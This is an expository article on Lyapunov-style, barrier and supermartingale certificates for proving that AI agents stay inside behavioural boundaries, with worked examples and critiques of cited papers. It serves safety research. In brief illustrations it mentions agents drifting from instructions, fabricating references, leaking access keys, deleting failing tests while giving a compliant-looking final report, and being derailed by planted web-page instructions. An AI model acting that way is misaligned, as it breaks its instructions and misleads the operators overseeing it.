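# Lyapunov-style certificates for AI agents: what can be proved about an agent staying inside a behavioural boundary

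## Agents, behavioural drift and Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov-style certificate is a function of a system's state whose change from one step to the next proves that the system cannot leave a chosen region, or bounds the probability that it leaves. The idea comes from nineteenth-century mechanics, and control engineers use it to verify robots, vehicles and aircraft. Since early 2026, several papers have applied it to AI agents, meaning language models that repeatedly choose an action and receive its result, sometimes over a very long session. Operators would like a proof that an agent stays within its instructions throughout. What a certificate can prove depends on the mathematical model of the agent and the assumptions made about its randomness.

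### The agent loop as a dynamical system

A dynamical system has a state and a rule that produces the next state from the current one. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for writing and enforcing rules on agents, describes a session as an alternating sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The state includes the conversation so far, the accumulated tool outputs, any working memory and the observable environment. An action is anything the agent outputs, such as a text reply, a tool call or a request to an outside service. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, adds the observation that comes back after each action. In each turn, the model reads the state s and emits an action a, the environment returns an observation o, and the surrounding software adds the action and observation to the record, giving the next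 state, s' = F(s, a, o).

The bookkeeping in F is deterministic, but the action and the observation are not. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same state can lead to different actions. Bhardwaj traces this noise to the sampling temperature (which sets how often less likely tokens come up), the truncation of the distribution, and small differences in floating-point arithmetic between machines. Tools add variation when a web page changes or a database call times out. Users add more, and some try to talk the agent out of its rules.

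Many next states are therefore possible from any one state, and a session is a single path through them. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) treat this as a main difference between a language model and a conventional supervisory component, because the language model's output has to be modelled as a draw from a distribution and may be plausible but wrong.

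Most theorems about such systems also require the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent has this property almost by definition if the state includes the whole transcript and everything relevant in the environment, but that state is too large to compute with.

### Two meanings of "drift"

Suppose a financial-advice agent is instructed to attach a risk disclosure to every recommendation. It does so for the first ten turns. The client then says twice that he knows the risks. By turn 30 the disclosure has shrunk to half a sentence, and by turn 50 it is gone. Each reply differs little from the one before it, but the agent is now outside its specification.

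Behavioural drift is the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its specification. Bhardwaj describes a customer-support agent whose tone loosens until it invents product features, and a research agent that starts from verified sources and ends up fabricating references. He suggests that drift occurs partly because the original instructions are diluted as the context grows, and because a model that builds on its own earlier output tends to amplify small shifts.

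Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, describe a related failure in systems of several agents, where a safety rule in the opening prompt weakens as the agents summarise, delegate and call tools. In one of their illustrations, a coding agent is told to delete nothing outside the login module, and after a few summaries the instruction has become "clean up irrelevant files". The illustration comes from a position paper and is not evidence of how often this happens, but it does show why a check on the final output is too weak. An agent may leak an access key or delete a failing test along the way and still produce code that compiles and a closing message that looks compliant. Any useful guarantee therefore has to cover the whole trajectory, since an adviser that drops its disclosures at turn 30 has broken its rule even if it resumes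 them at turn 40.

Stating such a guarantee requires a region, the set of states in which the agent should remain. For the adviser, this region might contain every state in which at most one of the last ten recommendations lacked a disclosure. The edge of the region is the behavioural boundary.

Mathematicians use "drift" differently, to mean the average change in a randomly changing quantity V over one step, given everything that has happened so far. *CENTRY* (2026), a probabilistic model for monitoring AI risk, uses "Lyapunov drift" in this sense. Its V is the sum of the squared amounts by which several risk ratings exceed their thresholds. Negative drift is desirable there because it means that the excess shrinks on average. Du and Chan use the word in a related sense, for the part of an equation of motion that acts without any control input.

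Both meanings of "drift" appear in Bhardwaj's model. He gives behavioural drift a score D, which follows a random differential equation with an average rate of change of α − γD. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) later restates this equation. A mathematician would call α − γD the drift of D, although D itself measures behavioural drift. "Expected change" is a safer name for the mathematical quantity, and it leaves "behavioural drift" for what happened to the adviser.

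### Lyapunov's argument

The case for wanting a proof at all is simple. A test samples trajectories, whereas a certificate covers every trajectory that the equations allow. A hundred test sessions without a violation still leave room, at 95 per cent confidence, for violations in nearly 3 per cent of sessions, and even that figure assumes that later users will behave like the testers. (Whether a real agent obeys the equations is a separate matter, and no certificate settles it.)

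In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method for proving that a mechanical system stays close to its undisturbed motion after a small push. The method avoids solving the equations of motion, which is usually impossible. It relies on finding a function V of the state that is zero at the undisturbed motion, positive everywhere else nearby, and never increasing as the system moves. Energy is the natural model for V. A marble in a bowl cannot climb higher than its energy permits, and we can know this without calculating its path. Lagrange's older theorem, that an equilibrium is stable where potential energy has a minimum, is a special case.

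Let F(x) be the state that follows x in a system that moves in steps, and suppose that V is non-negative and that V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) at every state. For any number c, the states at which V is at most c form a sublevel set of V. If a trajectory starts at x₀ in this set, then V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) ≤ c, so x₁ is in the set too. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the trajectory never leaves. Every sublevel set of V therefore has this property, which is called forward invariance.

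In continuous time, the rate of change of V along the motion replaces the difference V(F(x)) − V(x). *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents both versions. It describes a system in which a language model proposes certificates and proof software checks them.

The method is practical because it replaces a claim about an unlimited future with an inequality that covers only one step from each state. But the inequality has to hold at every state in the set, including states that no test has visited. Cao and colleagues screen each proposed certificate on sampled states before they attempt a proof, and they note that passing the screen does not guarantee that the certificate is valid.

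The argument also does not connect the sublevel set with the region one cares about. The constant function V = 5 meets both conditions for any system, and its sublevel sets are either empty or contain every state. A less trivial V can fail in the same way. Suppose V counts the missing disclosures among the adviser's last ten recommendations, and someone proves that V never rises. The agent could still send a client's records to a stranger while V is zero.

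So we must separately require that the sublevel set lie wholly inside the region. It must also contain the states from which the system can start. Cao and colleagues write this as a chain of inclusions, with the initial states inside the sublevel set and the sublevel set inside the chosen neighbourhood. The first condition requires c to be small enough and the second requires it to be large enough, and for some choices of V no value of c satisfies both.

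If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the system stays confined and, under mild technical conditions, also returns to the equilibrium after a disturbance. For an agent such as the adviser, this would mean going back to full disclosures after a lapse.

### A worked example with bounded noise

Let x be a behaviour score between 0, full compliance, and 1, and let it change by the rule

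x' = 0.8x + 0.1 + w, with |w| ≤ 0.05.

Here x' is the next value of the score. Each step multiplies the current score by 0.8, which we can read as the effect of enforcement, adds 0.1 for the natural drift away from the specification, and adds a disturbance w between −0.05 and 0.05. Without the disturbance, the score would settle at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.

Write e = x − 0.5 for the deviation from that resting point. Substitution gives e' = 0.8e + w, and therefore

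|e'| ≤ 0.8|e| + 0.05.

If |e| is at most 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A score that starts between 0.25 and 0.75 therefore stays in that range forever, whatever the disturbances.

The function V = |e| does not quite meet Lyapunov's condition, because at e = 0 it can rise by up to 0.05. The argument still works because V must fall whenever it exceeds 0.25 and cannot climb past 0.25 from below. A noisy system seldom allows a stronger guarantee. The same inequality also covers a start with V above 0.25, since the excess over 0.25 shrinks by at least a fifth at each step. From x = 1, the excess falls from 0.25 to at most 0.20, then 0.16, and is below 0.01 after fifteen steps.

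The interval must also fit inside the region the operator can tolerate. It does if the operator can accept any score up to 0.8. With a limit of 0.7, the theorem still holds but doesn't guarantee that the score stays within the limit, because eight consecutive disturbances of +0.05 raise the score from 0.5 to about 0.708.

The result depends on two assumptions, the first being that the coefficient, 0.8, is below 1. For any coefficient a between 0 and 1 and noise limit b, the same calculation gives an interval extending b/(1 − a) to either side of the resting point. With a = 0.95 and the same noise limit, the interval extends 1.0 to either side, which covers every possible score. At a = 1 no interval works, because the deviation no longer shrinks between steps. Six disturbances of +0.05 in a row would then move the score from 0.5 past 0.75. Above 1, any existing deviation grows even without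 noise.

The other assumption is the hard limit on w. If w is instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of only 0.01, the chance of stepping over the edge from x = 0.75 in one step is about three in ten million. But the chance of leaving at the next step is above some fixed positive number from every point of the interval, so over an unlimited run the score leaves with probability 1. Bhardwaj's equation for D also has normally distributed noise, so no bounded interval is forward invariant under it. When the noise is unbounded, it makes sense to bound the exit probability, which is the chance that a trajectory leaves the region at least once within a stated horizon.

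For language-model agents, the hard limit looks like the more doubtful assumption. A single web page with planted instructions might take an agent from full compliance to a serious breach in one turn. Setting b = 0.5 allows for this, but the reach then becomes 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Du and Chan assume only that a language model's error is bounded in probability, and they allow a heavy tail, in which very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. They call the widespread lack of stability proofs for language models in control loops their field's central open problem.

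### Barrier functions

Often an operator only needs the system to stay out of a bad set, not to settle anywhere. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, built a certificate of this weaker property for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. For the continuous part, the certificate is a function B of the state that is positive at every unsafe state, is zero or negative at every starting state, and never increases along the motion for any disturbance in a given set. Since B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, no trajectory can reach an unsafe state, where B is positive. Unlike a Lyapunov function, B needs no equilibrium and may take negative values, but it does not prove convergence, so the system may keep moving among safe states indefinitely.

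The noisy score shows how much less this requires. If only scores above 0.8 are bad, we can use B(x) = x − 0.75. Whenever x is at most 0.75, the next value is at most 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.75, so B never becomes positive. The argument uses only the upper limit on w, so disturbances toward compliance can be arbitrarily large.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a looser version, which allows B to increase anywhere except at states where B is zero. This condition is too weak to guarantee safety. Suppose x moves to the right at speed 1, the starting states are at or below −1, the unsafe states are at or above 1, and B(x) = x³. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only point where B is zero. Every condition holds, but the system still travels from −1 to 1 in two units of time. Cao and colleagues fix this by requiring that, wherever B is zero, its gradient is non-zero and the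 system moves strictly towards the safe side.

Checking only the boundary also cannot prove that an agent stays inside its region, because agents move in steps. One tool call can take an agent from deep inside the region to far outside without passing through any state on the boundary. The step-by-step version that Cao and colleagues state is therefore stricter, requiring every state on the safe side, however far from the edge, to have its successor on the safe side.

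That condition usually fails somewhere when the noise is unbounded. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) extends the method to random systems, where the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that a trajectory ever reaches the unsafe set.

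## What "staying inside" can mean for a random system

For a random system, "bounded" can refer to at least five different claims. The strongest is that the system never leaves its region, whatever the noise. The next three, from stronger to weaker, limit the probability that it ever leaves, that it leaves within T steps, or that it is outside at one given moment. The weakest limits only the average of some score. An adviser that must never send a client's records to a stranger needs a claim that covers its whole session, but a limit on the average may be enough if the concern is an occasional slip in tone.

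One example will serve for all five. Let V be a non-negative score of the adviser's departure from its instructions, with V = 0 for full compliance. The adviser leaves its region as soon as V reaches 1, and the session starts at V(x₀) = 0.1. Write V' for the next value of V and E[V'] for its average, given the present state. Suppose that at every state

E[V'] ≤ 0.9V + 0.02.

In the general form E[V'] ≤ ρV + b, the factor ρ = 0.9 represents the pull back towards compliance, and the term b = 0.02 represents the push away from it, which is present even at V = 0. Above V = 0.2 the pull is stronger, so the score falls on average. Below 0.2 the score may rise on average. For example, from 0.1 the average next value can be as high as 0.11.

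This inequality restricts only averages, so very different agents can satisfy it. The crudest example is an on-off adviser. If its current score is V, its next score is 1 with probability 0.9V + 0.02 and 0 otherwise. While compliant (V = 0), it has a 2 per cent chance of a breach at the next turn, and once in breach (V = 1), it has a 92 per cent chance of staying there. Its average next score is exactly 0.9V + 0.02, so any guarantee proved from the inequality alone must also hold for this adviser.

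### No exit under any allowed disturbance

The strongest claim is forward invariance under noise with a hard limit, as in the earlier worked example. It requires that from each state with V < 1, every allowed disturbance leads to another state with V < 1. If the next score never exceeds 0.9V + w, then w ≤ 0.1 is enough, because 0.9V + 0.1 is below 1 whenever V is. The inequality for E[V'] does not imply a hard limit on the noise. The on-off adviser satisfies that inequality but can still go from 0 to 1 in one turn.

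Worst-case guarantees can also be too loose to be very useful. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) simulated a system that follows x' = 0.99x + d, where d has mean zero and lies between −1 and 1. If d were −1 at every step, x would approach −100, so the worst-case certificate covers only the region x ≥ −100. But if d is uniformly distributed, x has a long-run standard deviation of about 4, so the edge of that region is about 24 standard deviations from the mean. For smaller regions, a certificate can at most bound the probability that x leaves.

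### A bounded chance of ever leaving

Take V ≥ 0 everywhere, and suppose that

E[V'] ≤ V at every state in the region.

A random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value is a supermartingale. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares it to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game. For any λ > 0 that marks the edge of the region,

P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(x₀)/λ.

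The inequality goes back to Ville in 1939, and *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) presents it as a stronger form of Markov's inequality. Under Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m at a single moment is at least λ at that moment with probability at most m/λ. Ville's inequality covers every time step at once with the same bound. The continuous-time version is often named after Doob, as in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*.

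*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare-event analysis, gives a short proof. It follows the process until V reaches λ or N steps have passed, whichever comes first. V is never expected to rise at the next step, so its average at the stopping point is at most V(x₀). If p is the probability that V reaches λ within N steps, that average is also at least λp, because V stops at λ or above on the paths that reach λ and at zero or above on the others. Hence λp ≤ V(x₀). This bound holds for every N, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching λ.

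The analysis ends when the agent first leaves the region, so the condition on E[V'] only has to hold inside it, and the agent's behaviour after a breach doesn't matter.

If b = 0 in the example, then E[V'] ≤ 0.9V, and the chance that the adviser ever leaves is at most 0.1, however long the session. The lecture notes *Stochastic stability* (2023) add that when b = 0 and ρ is below 1, the score tends to zero with probability 1, and exponentially fast.

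Kushner points out that the exit bound can be an equality if we know only that V does not rise on average. A gambler who starts with £10 and bets £1 at a time on a fair coin, until he has £100 or nothing, reaches £100 with probability exactly 0.1. When we know more about the process, a different function can give a tighter bound. Suppose that each turn multiplies the adviser's score by 0.6 or 1.2, with equal probability. The average factor is 0.9, as before. The average of the cubed factor is (0.216 + 1.728)/2 = 0.972, so V³ is also a supermartingale, and it starts at 0.001. The score reaches 1 exactly when its cube does, so the chance of ever leaving is at most one in a thousand. The fourth power does not work because its average factor is about 1.10, which is greater than 1.

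Setting b = 0 is a strong assumption because, at V = 0, it requires an average next score of zero. The score cannot be negative, so the next score must then be zero with certainty, which means a fully compliant adviser could never slip. Kushner, whose example is a market price under random shocks, says noise that vanishes at the target would be uncommon. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, make the same point about robots and look for a weaker condition. A language model seldom has a state in which the chance of a lapse is exactly zero, unless the surrounding software blocks the action.

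Sessions that start at different scores pose a smaller problem. The bound then uses the average of V(x₀), and it is useless if one session in a thousand starts at V = 1,000. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) fixes this with a version that caps each starting score at λ before averaging.

### A bounded chance of leaving within T steps

If b is positive, the score may keep creeping upwards, and the most we can ask is how likely an exit is within a session of T steps. The condition becomes

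E[V'] ≤ V + b at every state in the region,

and the bound is

P(V reaches λ within T steps) ≤ (V(x₀) + bT)/λ.

To see why, define W = V + b(T − t) after t steps. In each step, V gains at most b on average and b(T − t) falls by exactly b, so W is a supermartingale. It starts at V(x₀) + bT and is at least as large as V up to step T, so applying Ville's inequality to W gives the result. Steinhardt and Tedrake call a function like V a c-martingale. Their intuition is that a quantity that grows slowly on average takes a long time to become large. Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*, work directly with time-varying functions like W and obtain sharper bounds for continuous-time systems.

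The adviser meets the condition, since 0.9V + 0.02 is never more than V + 0.02. Its exit bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.02T, or 0.3 for ten steps and 0.5 for twenty. From 45 steps on, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information. If every tool call counts as a step, an agent that makes ten calls per request reaches 45 steps during only its fifth request.

Replacing 0.9V by V was wasteful, and we can recover part of the loss by looking at the margin, 1 − V. The average next margin is at least 0.98 − 0.9V, which is at least 0.98(1 − V). So the margin keeps at least 98 per cent of its value on average. Count it as zero from the moment of exit. Its average after T steps is then at least 0.9 × 0.98^T, and because the margin never exceeds 1, the probability of no exit must be at least that large. This gives

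P(exit within T steps) ≤ 1 − 0.9 × 0.98^T.

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) proves the general form for robot controllers, building on earlier work by Kushner. The new bound is 0.64 at 45 steps and 0.88 at 100 steps. The on-off adviser leaves within 45 steps with probability 0.63, so no argument from the average inequality alone could bring the 45-step bound below 0.63.

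Any further improvement requires knowing more about the noise. The 2024 paper by Cosner and colleagues uses Freedman's inequality, which requires limits on the variance and on how far a single step can exceed its expected value. Suppose no turn takes the adviser's score more than 0.1 above its expected value, and the standard deviation per turn is at most 0.05. Over 20 turns, the paper's formula bounds the probability of exit at about 0.07, compared with 0.40 from the margin argument. But a limit on single jumps is as doubtful for a language-model agent here as in the worst-case argument.

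Steinhardt and Tedrake assume normally distributed noise instead. They take V to be an exponential function of the squared deviation, minus 1, so that V at the edge of the region is enormous compared with its average rise per step. This lets them attempt very long horizons. In one test problem, they bound the chance that a pendulum balanced upright tilts more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps of their model.

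All of these are upper limits, so the actual risk may be far below a bound of 0.64. Xue (2024), in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, also derives conditions for lower limits on the exit probability. An operator could use a high lower limit to prove that an agent is not safe enough to deploy.

### Outside at one moment, and on average

So far the pull towards compliance has hardly mattered. It does all the work in the two weaker claims, which use the full inequality

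E[V'] ≤ ρV + b, with ρ < 1.

This is a Foster–Lyapunov condition, and *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability*, by Meyn and Tweedie (1993), is the standard book on the subject. Applying the inequality n times shows that the average of V after n steps is at most

ρⁿV(x₀) + b(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ).

The influence of the starting point fades, and the long-run mean is at most b/(1 − ρ). For the adviser, the mean after n steps is at most 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. This bound rises from 0.1 towards 0.2 but never exceeds it.

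Applying Markov's inequality to this average shows that, at any step fixed in advance, V is at least 1 with probability at most 0.2. For a late step this is a stationary bound, because it concerns where the process is at one moment, whereas the exit bounds above are path bounds. The 0.2 doesn't apply if an attacker watches the conversation and chooses when to strike, because that step isn't fixed in advance.

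Kushner bounds the long-run average another way, by adding up the expected changes in V. Since V cannot fall below zero, the expected falls over a long run cannot exceed the expected rises plus the starting value. For the adviser, this limits the average score over n turns to 0.2 + 1/n. Yüksel and Meyn (2013), in *Random-Time, State-Dependent Stochastic Drift for Markov Chains*, extend the theory to systems whose score falls only over several steps, at random intervals, which would suit an agent that a monitor corrects only occasionally.

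Agents with a long-run average score of 0.2 can behave very differently. One agent that satisfies the inequality has a score that rises slowly to 0.2 and stays there, so it never leaves the region. The on-off adviser has the same average but spends a fifth of its turns in breach. A third agent might score 0 for 99 per cent of the time and 20 for the rest. (On each turn, it jumps from 0 to 20 with probability 0.001, and stays at 20 with probability 0.901.) By Markov's inequality, a limit on the average also limits the chance of being outside at one moment, so the two claims are not strictly ranked. The average comes last because, on its own, it doesn't depend on where the edge of the region is.

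Unlike the exit bounds, both claims require the inequality to hold outside the region as well as inside, because the process continues after a breach. This requirement may be reasonable for an adviser whose tone has slipped. It is much less reasonable for one that has sent out a client's records, because later good behaviour cannot undo the disclosure.

Where the inequality does hold outside the boundary, it also limits recovery times. At any score of 0.5 or more, the adviser's score is expected to fall by at least 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 per turn. The average time to return below 0.5 is then at most V/0.03, by a result that Kushner gives, or about 33 turns from V = 1. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) use expected falls of this kind to prove that a system under a neural-network controller reaches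 a target set with probability 1. The system then stays there because they separately assume that no disturbance can push it out of the set.

### Why a small average does not keep a process inside

A random system can have a low probability of breach at any given turn and still be almost certain to breach eventually. At a late turn, the on-off adviser is in breach with probability 0.2, but the probability that it has been in breach at least once is 0.88 after 100 turns and 0.98 after 200, and tends to 1 in the long run. Adding up the stationary bounds for each turn doesn't give a useful bound for the whole path, because five turns at 0.2 each already sum to 1.

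Kushner drew this distinction for a market in which supply follows the previous price and random shocks disturb it. The price has "bounded paths in probability" if it is unlikely to be extreme at any given time, and "bounded paths" if it is unlikely ever to be extreme. He lists six notions of stability and finds that all except bounded paths hold when the shocks are independent and have bounded variance. He also warns that convergence to a stable long-run distribution gives little information about how the path behaves.

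The on-off adviser makes large jumps, but noise that is usually small has the same effect if it is unbounded and never fades. Let e measure the adviser's deviation in either direction, and let

e' = √0.9 · e + w,

where w is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.02. With V = e², the average next value is exactly 0.9V + 0.02, and the region is −1 < e < 1. In the long run V averages 0.2. At a late turn e is outside the region with probability of about 2.5 per cent, far below the 20 per cent that the theorem allows. Even so, a session of a thousand turns would on average spend about 25 of them outside.

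As with the normally distributed noise in the earlier worked example, the chance of leaving at the next step never falls below a positive minimum, so the process is certain to leave eventually. Here that minimum is only about 1.5 in a trillion, the chance at e = 0. The pull towards zero keeps the average low by making excursions rare and short, but it acts only after each disturbance has happened. A larger region delays the exit but doesn't prevent it. With the edges at −2 and 2, the process is outside on about one turn in 130,000, and it still leaves eventually with probability 1.

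Better control does not remove this minimum risk of leaving. Cosner and colleagues give the example of a controller that can place a system anywhere at each step, after which normal noise with standard deviation 1 moves it. If the region runs from −1 to 1, the best choice is the centre, and the risk of leaving is still more than 30 per cent at every step. A better choice of V doesn't help either. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that when the noise is normal and the safe set is bounded, any supermartingale certificate must give a zero probability of staying inside forever. Bhardwaj's drift score D can likewise have a small average and still eventually leave any bounded interval.

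### The five claims side by side

In the table, V is non-negative, the region is the set of states with V < λ, and the figures come from the example, where λ = 1.

| Claim | Condition on V | What a user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No exit under any allowed disturbance | From every state with V < λ, every possible next state also has V < λ | The agent never leaves while the disturbances keep to their limits. The example needs w ≤ 0.1. |
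| Bounded chance of ever leaving | E[V'] ≤ V inside the region | The chance of an exit is at most V(x₀)/λ in a session of any length: 0.1, but only if b = 0. |
| Bounded chance of leaving within T steps | E[V'] ≤ V + b inside the region | The chance of an exit by step T is at most (V(x₀) + bT)/λ: 0.5 for 20 steps, and no information from 45 steps on. |
| Bounded chance of being outside at one moment | E[V'] ≤ ρV + b everywhere, with ρ < 1 | At a late step fixed in advance, the chance of being outside is at most b/((1 − ρ)λ), or 0.2. The agent may have been outside before. |
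| Bounded average | E[V'] ≤ ρV + b everywhere, with ρ < 1 | The long-run average score is at most b/(1 − ρ), or 0.2. The agent may still leave repeatedly, and by a wide margin. |

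## How certificates are found and checked when the dynamics are known

Every bound so far requires an inequality to hold at every state in a region. We can check this by hand for a function as simple as V = |e|. A pendulum that a neural network balances upright is too complicated to check by hand, but a computer can do the proof because an engineer can write down everything it needs. Lechner and colleagues start from the equation that gives the next state, the policy (here a neural network that turns the state into a torque), and the probability distribution of the disturbances. The state is only two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity.

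Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a function V ≥ 0 with

E[V'] ≤ V − ε at every state outside a target set,

for some fixed ε > 0. Since V cannot fall below zero, the system must reach the target with probability 1. Computer scientists first used such functions to prove that randomised programs terminate. A classical stochastic Lyapunov function would also have to equal zero throughout the target, which is an awkward thing to ask of a neural network. A ranking supermartingale can take any non-negative values there. Even the requirement V ≥ 0 costs nothing, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a lowest value, and adding a constant to V raises that value to zero without altering any expected change.

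### The learner-verifier loop

The search alternates between a learner, which proposes a candidate certificate V, and a verifier, which tries to prove that V satisfies the required inequality. Lechner and colleagues use a version of this method.

1. The program lays a grid over the states outside the target and draws 20 random successors of each grid state.
2. The learner trains a neural network V. It penalises every grid state at which the average of V over the sampled successors is not below V by a set margin. A further penalty discourages steep functions.
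3. The verifier computes a guaranteed upper limit on E[V'] at every grid state and compares it with V minus the margin.
4. If the comparison fails at some states, the verifier returns them as counterexamples. The learner draws more successors there and trains again. The loop ends with a proof or, when time runs out, with the answer "unknown".

The learner can use random samples because a bad proposal only wastes time. The verifier needs a guaranteed upper limit on E[V'], and a sample average is only an estimate. It therefore divides the range of possible disturbances into cells and uses interval arithmetic, which applies the equations to whole ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. This gives an upper limit on V after any disturbance in each cell. The average of these limits, weighted by the probability of each cell, is an upper limit on E[V']. Lechner and colleagues compared this limit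 with averages over 1,000 simulated successors at 100 random states and found that it was close even with a modest number of cells.

### Why a finite check covers every state

The grid check extends to the states between grid points because each function involved has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Ld. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of V, the dynamics and the policy, and suppose every state lies within τ of a grid point.

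Now move from a grid point to a nearby state. V drops by at most τL_V. The next state shifts by at most τL_f(1 + L_π), because the action changes along with the state, so E[V'] rises by at most τL_V L_f(1 + L_π). Altogether, the gap between V and E[V'] shrinks by at most τK, where

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

The verifier therefore checks that E[V'] < V − τK at every grid point. If this holds, V falls on average at every state outside the target, and ε is the smallest margin by which the inequality holds on the grid.

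The behaviour score from the first worked example illustrates the margin. Let x' = 0.8x + 0.1 + w again, with w now uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. The target is the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, which no trajectory leaves, and V = |x − 0.5|. Outside the target, the disturbance is too small to carry the score across 0.5, so E[V'] = 0.8V. V therefore falls on average by 0.2V, which is at least 0.05. Here K = 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so with τ = 0.02 the margin is 0.036, and 14 grid points cover the states outside the target. The smallest average fall on the grid is 0.054, at the points 0.27 from the centre. Subtracting the margin proves that V falls on average by at least 0.018 at every state outside the target.

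The true minimum is 0.05, and the difference affects the earlier bound on recovery time, here V/ε. From x = 1, the bound is 28 steps instead of 10. With a coarser grid, τ = 0.05, the margin grows to 0.09 and the check fails near the target, although V is a valid certificate. A steep V has the same effect, which is why the learner penalises steepness.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) avoids the grid margin by applying interval arithmetic to the states as well. The method covers the region with boxes, leaving no gaps, and bounds the expected change in V over each whole box. For example, in a box of scores between 0.25 and 0.35 from the centre, the highest E[V'] is 0.28 and the lowest V is 0.25, so the bounds don't show that V is expected to fall. When the box is cut in half, the figures are 0.24 and 0.25 in the inner half and 0.28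 and 0.30 in the outer half, so both halves pass. The program splits only the boxes that fail.

### What neural certificates have proved

Lechner and colleagues tested their method on the pendulum and on a second system with two state variables. In both, the absolute values of the two variables add up to at most 0.5 at the start and at most 0.2 in the target. The loop took two rounds and about three minutes for the pendulum, and four rounds and just over nine minutes for the other system, which used a finer grid. For each system, the certificate proves that the controller brings the system to the target with probability 1 from every starting state.

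This proves only that the system reaches the target, and staying there remains a separate assumption. The paper also defines the dynamics so that the system never leaves the larger set on which V exists, so an operator who cares about the outer edge learns nothing about it from this certificate.

Neustroev and colleagues certify that a system avoids unsafe states. Suppose V is at most α at every starting state, is at least β at every unsafe state, and falls on average everywhere in between. By Ville's inequality, the system then reaches its target before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − α/β. With α = 1 and β = 10, this bound is 90 per cent. After training, the verifier recalculates α and β from its guaranteed bounds, so the certified probability doesn't depend on how well the training went.

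Their systems run in continuous time, where noise contributes to the expected change through the curvature of V. Ignoring this term can lead to badly wrong conclusions about the system's behaviour. In their example, a quantity that grows at a rate of 0.4 times its size would grow without limit if there were no noise, but random shocks proportional to its size, with a coefficient above about 0.89, drive it to zero. They trained certificates for a pendulum and for a two-variable version of a process common in financial mathematics. Each verification averaged 15 seconds for the pendulum and 21 for the other system, and a successful run needed about 3 and 11 verifications respectively.

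### Staying in the target

In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022), Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues try to drop the assumption that the system cannot leave its target. They train the controller and the certificate together and report success on two tasks, one of them a pendulum.

Their certificate must satisfy E[V'] ≤ V − ε wherever V ≥ M. Outside the target, V must be at least M + L_VΔ + δ, where Δ is the longest distance the system can move in one step. The states with V ≤ M then form a core inside the target. A system that steps out of the core has V at most M + L_VΔ, so it is still in the target, and V would have to climb by a further δ against its average fall before the system could get out. Ville's inequality limits the chance of this to

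p = (M + L_VΔ)/(M + L_VΔ + δ).

Ansaripour and colleagues infer that the system leaves the target N times with probability at most p^N, and hence that it eventually stays there permanently.

The inference fails because p covers a single excursion from the core, and nothing limits the number of excursions. Take a score between 0 and 100 that rises by 1 with probability 0.4 and falls by 1 with probability 0.6, but stays put if a step would take it outside that range. Let V be the score itself, with M = 1 and δ = 1, and let the target be all scores below 3. Both L_V and Δ equal 1, and V falls by at least 0.2 on average wherever it is 1 or more, so every condition holds. But at any moment there is a 6.4 per cent chance that the next three steps are all rises, which would take any score to 3 or higher, so the score keeps leaving the target indefinitely.

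Such a certificate proves that the system always returns to the core. A controller may also keep its system in the target, for instance because the noise is bounded, but showing this requires a separate proof of forward invariance.

The probability of staying that Neustroev and colleagues give has a similar weakness. Their certificate puts no condition on V in an innermost set, and their theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. The noise in their pendulum equation has constant strength. Such a pendulum eventually leaves any bounded target with probability 1, so no positive probability of staying forever can be correct for it. (Their bound on reaching the target before an unsafe state is unaffected.)

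Requiring E[V'] ≤ V inside the core as well would repair the argument of Ansaripour and colleagues. But then V could never increase from its lowest value, so the system would need a noise-free state there. Assuming b = 0 was a strong assumption for the same reason. For most noisy systems, a bound over T steps is the realistic goal.

### Certificates proposed by a language model

LLM2Cert, by Cao and colleagues, replaces the neural network with a formula. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes the formula and, if the system being certified needs one, a controller. These systems follow ordinary equations of motion without noise. The proof that the language model writes is about these systems, not the language model itself.

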